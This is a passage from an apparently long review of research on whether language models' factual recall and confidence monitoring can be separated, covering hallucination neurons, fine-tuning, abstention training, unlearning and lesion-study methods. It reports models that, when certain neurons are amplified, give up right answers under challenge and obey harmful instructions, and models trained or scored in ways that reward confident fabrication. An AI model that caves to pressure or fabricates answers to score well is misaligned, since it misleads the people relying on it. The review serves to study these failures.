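The final selections of H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. On new TriviaQA questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, using these neurons to identify the wrong answers gave 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. The H-neurons also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about invented things. But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on invented things was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

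Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. The models generally became more compliant as the factor increased. They more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading passages, gave up right answers when challenged, and obeyed harmful instructions. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 3 4B, whose tendency to give way to a challenge rose and then fell.

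The researchers infer that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which results in fabrication among other things. If so, these neurons would be more like a control on the answering threshold than a monitoring signal. A model with a strong tendency to comply might answer even when its confidence is low. But the four tests don't establish that H-neurons control the threshold, because none measured how often the model abstained on ordinary factual questions or how well its confidence tracked accuracy.

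These results can't establish that recall was spared either. When choosing the penalty strength, Gao and colleagues favoured values that gave good error detection and kept TriviaQA performance high with the H-neurons suppressed. This was sensible if they wanted a safe intervention, but if suppressing the neurons leaves recall intact, that is partly because the researchers selected them for it.

### Many sets would do

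In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Between four and nine of the 348,160 neurons were enough for detection.

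The specific neurons selected were much less important than the original study implied. Of the 22 selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. When two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier can use either, and a penalty that favours using few neurons may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped. When the researchers instead used a penalty that spreads weight across related neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions.

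If many neurons carry the same signal, removing a handful in a lesion study may have little effect even when the signal matters. If removing them does have an effect, that doesn't show that the model does its checking in those neurons.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) went further and argued that different subjects involve different neurons. Across five models and six domains, their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the domain they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. However, the domains included financial sentiment, moral judgment and finding flaws in computer code, where wrong answers are seldom fabrications. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, and all six of their transfers between question sets beat chance, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. It is more plausible that factual errors share a signal that many different sets of neurons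 can pick up.

### The random-neuron baseline

Cavus and colleagues also suppressed the neurons they had found and reported a small but significant loss of accuracy "beyond random baselines".

| Accuracy | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-neurons suppressed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers suppressed | 48.2% | 50.4% |

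On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only 1.0 point is specific to the H-neurons. On BioASQ, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, a larger change in the opposite direction. The significance test compared suppressing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons, so it shows that suppression had an effect but not that the choice of neurons mattered.

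The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Doubling the H-neurons lowered accuracy too, though only slightly on TriviaQA, which looks more like a general disturbance than specific control over fabrication. The scoring counted explicit refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would have lost accuracy even if it retained every fact. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability after the intervention, and they say a broader loss of capability could explain their result.

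A small ablation can have a much clearer effect on how a model expresses doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suppressed 20 features associated with statements of possibility. Before the suppression, the model completed prompts that called for such statements correctly, with suitably uncertain wording. With the features fully off, it got none of them right and used confident words such as "is" and "did" instead. Suppressing 20 random features left it 99% correct. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to statements of necessity changed nothing, perhaps because confident wording is the model's default and does not depend on a few features.

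This is a striking single dissociation, and its random baseline is far more convincing than the one for H-neurons. But the dissociation is between two ways of wording a statement, and the experiment did not test whether the model could still recall facts. The model might have lost its estimate of how likely the statement was, or only the means of expressing that estimate.

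## Does fine-tuning change knowledge, checking or both?

Fine-tuning can change both what a model recalls and how readily it answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that it can also make a model fabricate more. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked the model each question under ten different prompts, with both greedy decoding and sampling, and called a fact unknown if the right answer never came up. Then they varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size constant.

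The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at test questions that had not appeared in training. A straight line fitted the results well (R² of 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the shares of the training set that are known facts and unknown facts the model has learned. The line predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and 36.4% if half the facts were unknown.

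Training only on unknown facts did the most harm. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions whose answers it had originally known best, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts. Stopping early, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts, kept the figure at 95.6%.

### Damage or guessing

One explanation is that storing new facts damages old ones. Another is that the training rewards the model for answering every question, even when it has no basis for an answer, so it learns to guess. The two explanations predict different results.

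| | Damage | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice accuracy on old facts | Falls | Stays the same |
| AUROC of confidence | Can stay the same | Stays the same if only the threshold drops, but falls if the model becomes equally confident in everything |
| Abstention | Rises, if monitoring still works | Falls |

The 2024 result fits the damage account better. The model answered every test question in the main experiment, and a lower threshold for answering can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

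Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless favoured a version of the guessing account, in which the model learns to give answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge. Their main evidence was that the harm spread to seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where one thing is located could make the model worse at saying who founded another, although unknown facts had a smaller effect on these questions (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). But a habit of guessing could lower forced-choice accuracy only by stopping the model from using facts it holds, which would be a failure of access rather than of checking.

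### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it knew well that were not in the training data. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. This drop did not occur when the researchers trained only on known facts, so the new facts caused it, not fine-tuning in general.

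Researchers have proposed two remedies. If a model needs to learn a task but no new facts, developers can train only its attention layers. If it does need new facts, they can use self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a frozen copy. They then continue training on both known and new facts, penalizing the model whenever its next-token probabilities move away from those of the copy.

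| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feedforward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Both remedies, self-distillation and attention-only training, also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions that contain facts only incidentally. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the best score in any run, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. However, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from the model's starting score.

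To find the mechanism, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model was trained on a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points.

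The researchers also tried names that mixed the two styles, with 10,000 places of each type. Before training, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for each type and its activations for real cities, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity rose from 0.45 for identifiers to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 as the names became more realistic. The loss of accuracy rose in the same order, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

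They explain this by treating the model as a single memory in which each subject has a "key", the list of numbers that represents it. When training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it also changes the score of Greece as an answer for Milan:

change in Milan's score for Greece ≈ push towards Greece × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

As a simplified example, suppose that Italy's score is 2 points higher than Greece's as the answer for Milan, and that fine-tuning on invented Greek places raises Greece's score by 4 times the overlap. If the overlap is 0.71, Greece gains 2.84 points and overtakes Italy. If it is 0.45, Greece gains only 1.8 and the model still answers "Italy". A fact with a smaller lead would be lost sooner, so weakly held facts should be the most vulnerable.

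Kaplan and colleagues argue that the guessing account can't explain why identifiers did so little harm, because the model practised answering about unfamiliar places equally often whether they had identifiers or name-like names. This argument is not decisive, since a habit of guessing could also spread by similarity, and a model that learns to guess about "Loc_fcfb46ee" need not start guessing about Milan. Their measurements inside the model are harder to explain by guessing. The activations for real places drifted by about 11% when the model learned name-like places, but by only about 5% when it learned identifiers or was trained with self-distillation.

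The damage account is therefore well supported for old facts. But the accuracy scores don't show whether the model also became less confident about the facts it lost. If it did, a model that was free to abstain might have declined to answer those questions.

### Erased or out of reach

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference may have made old facts harder to recall without erasing them. An earlier experiment suggests that many of the facts survive. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about either 1,000 of those people or the 1,000 it had never seen. They kept the other 1,000 people it had been taught about for testing.

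When all the training facts of one type (such as majors) were new, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on real-world questions also fell. A few new facts of one type did more harm alone than alongside known facts of the same type.

Dang and colleagues then trained a model on new facts first and finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the training data. Its accuracy on the test people approached that of a model trained only on known facts. The final stage contained no information about the test people, so it could not have retaught those facts. They must still have been in the model after the earlier training, which had only made them harder to access.

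The researchers attribute the failure to attention. After learning new facts, the model gave less attention to the person's name in the question, and training that held the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the harm. The "unknown" feature in Gemma also reduced attention to names. However, when Kaplan's group trained only the feedforward layers, performance on held-out facts fell just as much, even though the attention layers' parameters had not changed. Attention may still have shifted because those layers received different inputs, but the cause would then be in the feedforward layers.

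The two groups also disagree about what makes the harm spread. In Dang's experiments, it spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17–19 points on reworded tasks that shared most of their words with the training task, and by 6–7 points on tasks that shared fewer. Similarity of meaning made little difference. But Kaplan's identifiers did almost no harm, even though they appeared in questions about the same relation as the real places, so similar wording can't be enough. The names probably have to resemble each other as well.

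### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning also teaches a model what to do when it doesn't know the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two different sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. When tested on new questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter if the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of letters that its training set had used for unfamiliar questions.

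According to the researchers, a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its errors by making a blind guess that suits those questions as a group. It then makes the same guess on later unfamiliar questions. If the unfamiliar training questions all have specific answers, the model will produce specific answers it has no basis for.

They tested this on trivia questions with three sets of labels. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

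This control is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can change checking separately from how often it teaches a model to abstain. The model must already have had some signal of familiarity, because it could apply "I don't know" to questions that the labels had never covered. The familiar-name features in Gemma also existed before chat training. Training determined whether the model's abstentions depended on its familiarity signal. The model trained on random labels resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's case of a person whose doubt hardly affects whether they answer.

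### Why guessing pays

Developers also train and choose models by their test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the earlier formula gives an answer an expected score of p, the probability that it is right, so answering beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that picks birthdays at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on 1,000 questions it would average about 3 points and 997 false statements. A model that abstains every time earns nothing and ranks lower. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate an abstention below an answer containing a fabrication.

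They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much if all the other tests still favour guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows the incentive at work. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The expected reward for answering was therefore

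2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

In one version, the model lost 3 points for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, so answering was better whenever it had any chance of being right. In the other, it lost nothing for abstaining, so answering was better only when its chance of being right was above 0.6. Rewards for right and wrong answers were the same in both versions, but as questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more.

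The incentive from test scores affects how confident a model must be before it answers. It doesn't remove facts from the model, so it can't explain why forced-choice accuracy drops after training on new facts. The calculation also doesn't show how much of a released model's fabrication comes from test scores, since that depends on how the developers used the scores.

### Training a model to abstain

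Much of the work on training models to abstain follows the method Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every question in a training set and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" for questions it had got right and "I am unsure" for the rest.

The R-Tuning paper measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy at successive cut-offs. On factual questions from subjects absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision can't separate checking from knowledge. A model that ranked its answers at random would score roughly its overall accuracy, so learning more facts would raise its score even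 if its checking didn't improve.

Gekhman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which they replaced the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0% right. The new labels therefore reduced wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions, but also reduced right answers from 43.0% to 36.3%. With these labels, the answers the model gave no longer became less accurate as training continued. Both the damage and guessing accounts predict this benefit, because the new labels gave the model no new facts to store and no practice at guessing.

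To find out whether knowledge stayed fixed, researchers need to score the answers that a model would otherwise withhold. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B each training question five times and gave more weight in training to facts it knew better. If it was never right, they added a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer. The model therefore learned to answer before marking any doubt, so the researchers could score every answer.

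The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version of R-Tuning that used the same token. The shares of wrong answers marked doubtful are calculated from the accuracy and error rates the researchers report.

| | General questions | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy: R-Tuning | 30.3% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
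| Accuracy: knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Right answers marked doubtful: R-Tuning | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Wrong answers marked doubtful: R-Tuning | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Right answers marked doubtful: knowledge-weighted | 11% | 22% | 4% |
| Wrong answers marked doubtful: knowledge-weighted | 56% | 51% | 22% |

Accuracy changed by no more than two points, while the share of answers marked doubtful changed greatly. This is a clearer single dissociation than in the steering experiments, because the researchers measured accuracy on every question after the intervention.

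However, teaching the model to express doubt lowered its average accuracy by about two points, and the weighting masked part of this drop. When the researchers kept the weighting but removed the "I don't know" token from training, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 39.2%.

The knowledge-weighted model also marked far fewer right answers as doubtful than R-Tuning did, but that doesn't mean its signal was better throughout. It marked fewer wrong answers too. For a yes-or-no mark, AUROC is

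(1 + share of wrong answers marked − share of right answers marked) / 2

By this formula, the newer, knowledge-weighted model scored higher than R-Tuning on general questions (0.73 versus 0.70) and medical questions (0.65 versus 0.57), but lower on science questions (0.59 versus 0.65). Part of its apparent advantage therefore came from expressing doubt less often.

### Learning to check an answer

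Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to test their own answers before giving them. They built the training examples in five steps.

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a related question to probe that answer, for instance by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
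5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer, and if not, with an abstention.

Some of these examples contain wrong answers, which the model might learn as facts. The researchers therefore tried "masking" the wrong answers, which leaves them visible as context but doesn't train the model to reproduce them. They compared the method with training a model to abstain on questions it had got wrong. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA.

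| Share of all questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained where the original model was right | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Trained to abstain on its errors | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Self-verification, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| Self-verification, wrong answers masked | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |

Without masking, self-verification produced slightly fewer wrong answers than the simpler training and 6.2 points more right ones. Changing only the threshold could not have done both, so self-verification must have improved either the candidate answers or the signal.

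Fine-tuning did change some of the answers. With masking, the model abstained on 4.8% of questions that the original had got right, so both could have been right on at most 72.2% of questions. The model with masking got 74.3% right, so at least 2.1% were questions that the original had not got right. Altinisik and colleagues report no material loss on a broad test of knowledge, but they did not score the answers the model withheld. Their results show that the model became more selective, but not how much of the improvement came from checking.

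The training worked much less well with examples from another model family. Qwen models trained on Gemma's examples, and Gemma models trained on Qwen's, abstained on only 0.3–4.1% of questions. The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently. A simpler possibility is that the examples teach a model to abstain on questions the other model can't answer, rather than those it can't answer itself. Kang's random labels similarly didn't match the gaps in Llama's knowledge.

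### When training removes a fact

Abstention training can change whether a model answers without greatly changing its knowledge. Showing a double dissociation would also require an intervention that removes knowledge but leaves monitoring intact, such as the hypothetical Intervention 1. With a suitable threshold, the model would then decline many questions about the facts it had lost.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model, for reasons such as privacy or safety. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. RMU, one of the most effective at removing the knowledge, trains the model to produce random internal activations for text on the topic. A model trained with RMU fabricated a description of Vioxx when asked about the drug, a painkiller that its maker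 withdrew because of heart risks.

The table shows how often models declined questions on the removed topic, and how often they declined both the original question and a follow-up.

| | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| After RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

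RMU removed the knowledge, but the model did not start to abstain. This counts against the idea that a model will automatically detect a missing fact and decline to answer. It doesn't prove that monitoring failed, because the model almost never declined these questions even before unlearning. The confidence it needed to answer may have been so low that a large fall in confidence would have made no difference. RMU also scrambles activations that monitoring might depend on, so it could have damaged both recall and monitoring.

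The model may also have kept the signs of familiarity that normally lead it to answer. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that steering models away from memorised answers left the subject and the type of question intact, so the models supplied plausible wrong answers. That resembles Claude's error about Karpathy, whose name it recognised. The right answer can also keep some probability after the model stops giving it, in which case the intervention has caused an access failure rather than a knowledge gap.

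Other methods only appeared to produce the right combination. A model trained to say "I don't know" about the topic, without RMU, declined often but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it had kept the knowledge. Models trained to make the correct answers less probable often chose "I don't know" when it was a fifth option in a fixed position, but they also chose "I like the weather in California" when Gu and colleagues put that sentence in the same place. When the researchers shuffled the options, these models picked "I don't know" about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

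Editing a fact by training in a false replacement is even less suitable as a test, because the training reinforces a specific wrong answer that the model's checking would then have no basis for rejecting.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "machine unlearning", argues that fabrication is an expected consequence of removing information. Unlearning aims to produce the model that developers would have got if they had never trained on the data, and that model might fabricate too. Abstention is a separate goal that requires its own training.

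ReVa, the method Gu's group proposes, does this by recording a model's activations on 20 questions that it declined after RMU. It then trains the model to produce similar activations whenever the removed topic comes up. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images and text, with one training objective that suppresses the answer and another that teaches selective refusal. Both methods can combine forgetting with abstention, but they teach the model to decline the same topic they remove. The model could therefore refuse because it recognises the topic, even if it cannot notice that a fact is missing.

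## What test on a model would answer the objections to dissociation?

Some of the objections to double dissociations arise because nobody can repeat a brain injury, and HM and KF had only one each. Researchers can damage the same model thousands of times, restore it exactly after each lesion, and read every activation while it runs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that studying a model is almost the reverse of most research on causes, because researchers know every connection in the network but its parts have no obvious meaning.

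In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise at each of the 40 layers of LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles pictures and text. They tested ten strengths of noise on ten different proportions of each layer, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. With 185 pictures to name each time, the model made about 37 million naming attempts. With this much repetition, researchers can measure how often each deficit occurs.

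A patient's brain also adapts in the months after an injury. A model's parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so researchers can test a damaged model before it relearns anything. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged some of a model's modules, then restored much of its language ability by retraining the intact ones.

### When other parts compensate

A model can compensate for damage without further training. McGrath's group removed attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that matters for recall may therefore seem unimportant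 when researchers remove it alone.

Compensation need not be a reaction to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Other parts opposed the verdict even in the intact model, and opposed it less as the researchers weakened the signal. Each part's contribution E followed roughly a straight line:

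E = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed, and −1 with the signal for the opposite verdict. If a and γ are both −1, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and −1 when the signal is removed. The part is a counterweight that opposes the signal's effect less strongly after the removal, which can look like compensation for the lost signal. Of 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind.

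Researchers usually ablate a part by replacing its output with zeros, its average, or its output for another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues show that each of these methods sets λ to a different value for every question, and the researcher chooses none of these values. That is a good reason to vary the strength of a lesion deliberately. Their evidence that compensation has a single explanation is less general, since it comes mainly from one true-or-false task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined ordinary text and found that compensation varied greatly from one word to the next.

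Rushing and Nanda also identified an artefact that matters for any measure of confidence. Before a model scores the next token, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing an attention head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Suppose one answer's score is 2 higher than its only rival's, which gives it a probability of 88%. If an ablation elsewhere enlarges all the scores by a tenth, the lead becomes 2.2 and the probability 90%. The model is now more confident but has no more information about whether it is right. If the enlargement differs between questions, it can also change how the answers rank by confidence, and so change AUROC. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the compensation they measured to this effect. Ahmad's group, which altered a signal instead of deleting a head, put it at no more than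 4.5%.

### States the model never meets

An ablation can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. If researchers combine the horizontal coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the new state activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer through that pathway instead of the usual one.

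In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then trained interventions to change the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways were of a kind that made individual neurons behave abnormally, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through those pathways. The distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones didn't distinguish these interventions from the others. The frequency of this problem in unmodified models is less clear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, almost no successes relied on neurons outside their normal range, but in one test of Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did.

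A simple control is to disturb the model by the same amount in the same place without removing the same information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) did this in image classifiers. It calculated the change that an ablation makes to the activations, shuffled its values among the channels, and applied the shuffled version instead. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In another model, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the method can detect a block whose content matters. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, which suggests that when only one block was removed,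 the others compensated for it.

It is also unclear what to remove. A neuron may serve many features, each of which may be spread over many neurons, so removing one neuron can damage several abilities slightly without abolishing any. Grant and colleagues note that many methods treat directions in the activations, not neurons, as the basic units. A thorough search would try removing neurons, directions, attention heads and whole layers.

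### Choosing a lesion for its effect

With so many possible lesions, some will look selective by luck. Suppose 1,000 lesions all leave a model's true accuracy at 50%, and researchers test each on a fresh sample of 200 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the best should be about 61%. Researchers who reported only that lesion would seem to have found one that spares knowledge, but it would score about 50% on new questions.

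Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reports that it is still common in neuroscience and other fields. The remedy is to test the chosen lesion on independent data, because the chance fluctuations that led to the choice do not carry over to the new data, as *The random analyst* (2026) explains.

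Testing a lesion on new questions doesn't remove bias in the measure used to select it. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) criticises a method that used a judge's labels of "fair" and "unfair" both to select attention heads and to evaluate the effect of changing them. The labels partly reflected response length, so a lesion that only changed length could look effective at both stages, even with separate data. Similarly, researchers who use token probabilities to select and test a monitoring lesion may find one that only distorts those probabilities. The test should include a second measure of confidence, such as the model's own rating.

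### Lesion studies of language

Recent attempts to give models something like aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, show how much these precautions matter. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. For each lesion, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. They then gave the models short language tasks and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the responses for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning and repetition.

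Attention and feedforward lesions were almost equally harmful overall, with at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses respectively, but the symptoms differed. Feedforward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage affected fluency and word forms relatively more. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, and 8.1 when the lesions removed a whole matrix.

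To rule out general damage, Roll and colleagues compared attention and feedforward lesions of the same severity in the same model and layer. The difference between them remained when they matched lesions by number of symptoms or length of response, replaced weights with averages instead of zeros, or used another model to score the text. This is good evidence that the two kinds of layer contribute differently to language. But the difference is small, and the scores for individual symptoms depended on the scorer. The difference also doesn't show that either kind of layer has an ability of its own. Attention and feedforward layers do different jobs by design, much like the two parts of Plaut's reading network.

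*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) instead searched for lesions that produced a chosen type of aphasia. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's leaves it fluent but hard to understand. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich, then searched for lesions in three steps.

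1. Switch off each attention head alone and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier assigns the resulting text to the chosen type.
2. Switch off heads together, in that order, until the classifier gives the type a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to stay above 0.5.

The search reached its target in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type. The classifier had a separate category for scrambled machine text, such as loops and stray brackets, to exclude general breakdown. If the intact model answered "yes" when asked whether it knew the Cinderella story, the lesioned model also had to answer "yes". That is weak evidence of intact knowledge, since a model could answer "yes" without being able to recall anything.

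On new prompts, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions still did harm, since across all the successful ones the models' median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The lesions for the two types also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The researchers conclude that they isolated circuits for distinct language functions, but damaging a circuit for grammar should affect grammar in more than one story. The search had probably found general damage that happened to make one particular answer look like the chosen type.

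Steering generalised better than lesioning. The researchers built steering vectors from the patients' transcripts and chose the layer and strength using one task. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers when the same models were lesioned. Testing on new material can therefore show whether an effect generalises.

Comparing a lesion with random lesions of the same size is not enough either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, removed the parts that had contributed most when they trained a model on patients' speech. This lowered its score on a clinical test more than removing random parts did. But the main measure was one overall score, so the result shows the chosen parts were important without showing that they served a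 particular ability. In the model with ordinary feedforward layers, lesions for the two types of aphasia ended up lowering the score by similar amounts.

### Designing the test

A test of recall and monitoring should begin with a few thousand factual questions, of which the intact model gets perhaps 60% right. After each lesion, researchers measure forced-choice accuracy and how well token probabilities and the model's own confidence ratings each separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). They then repeat the questions, letting the model abstain, to find its threshold for answering. They also check ordinary language ability to identify lesions that only scramble the output.

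New errors can themselves change AUROC, so researchers should also compare the damaged and intact models' AUROC using only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. Any fall on these questions comes from changes in confidence, not from a new mix of errors.

Next, the researchers divide the questions into two sets with no facts in common. They use the first set to search for a lesion that mainly reduces accuracy (Lesion K, for knowledge) and another that mainly reduces AUROC (Lesion M, for monitoring). They may look for lesions that spare the other ability, as long as they fix their choices and predictions before using the second set. Yang and colleagues predicted in advance that LLaVA, which does not process the sounds of words, would not share patients' difficulties with particular pictures for two kinds of sound-based error. The results matched this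 prediction, although LLaVA did share the patients' difficulties for a third kind of sound-based error.

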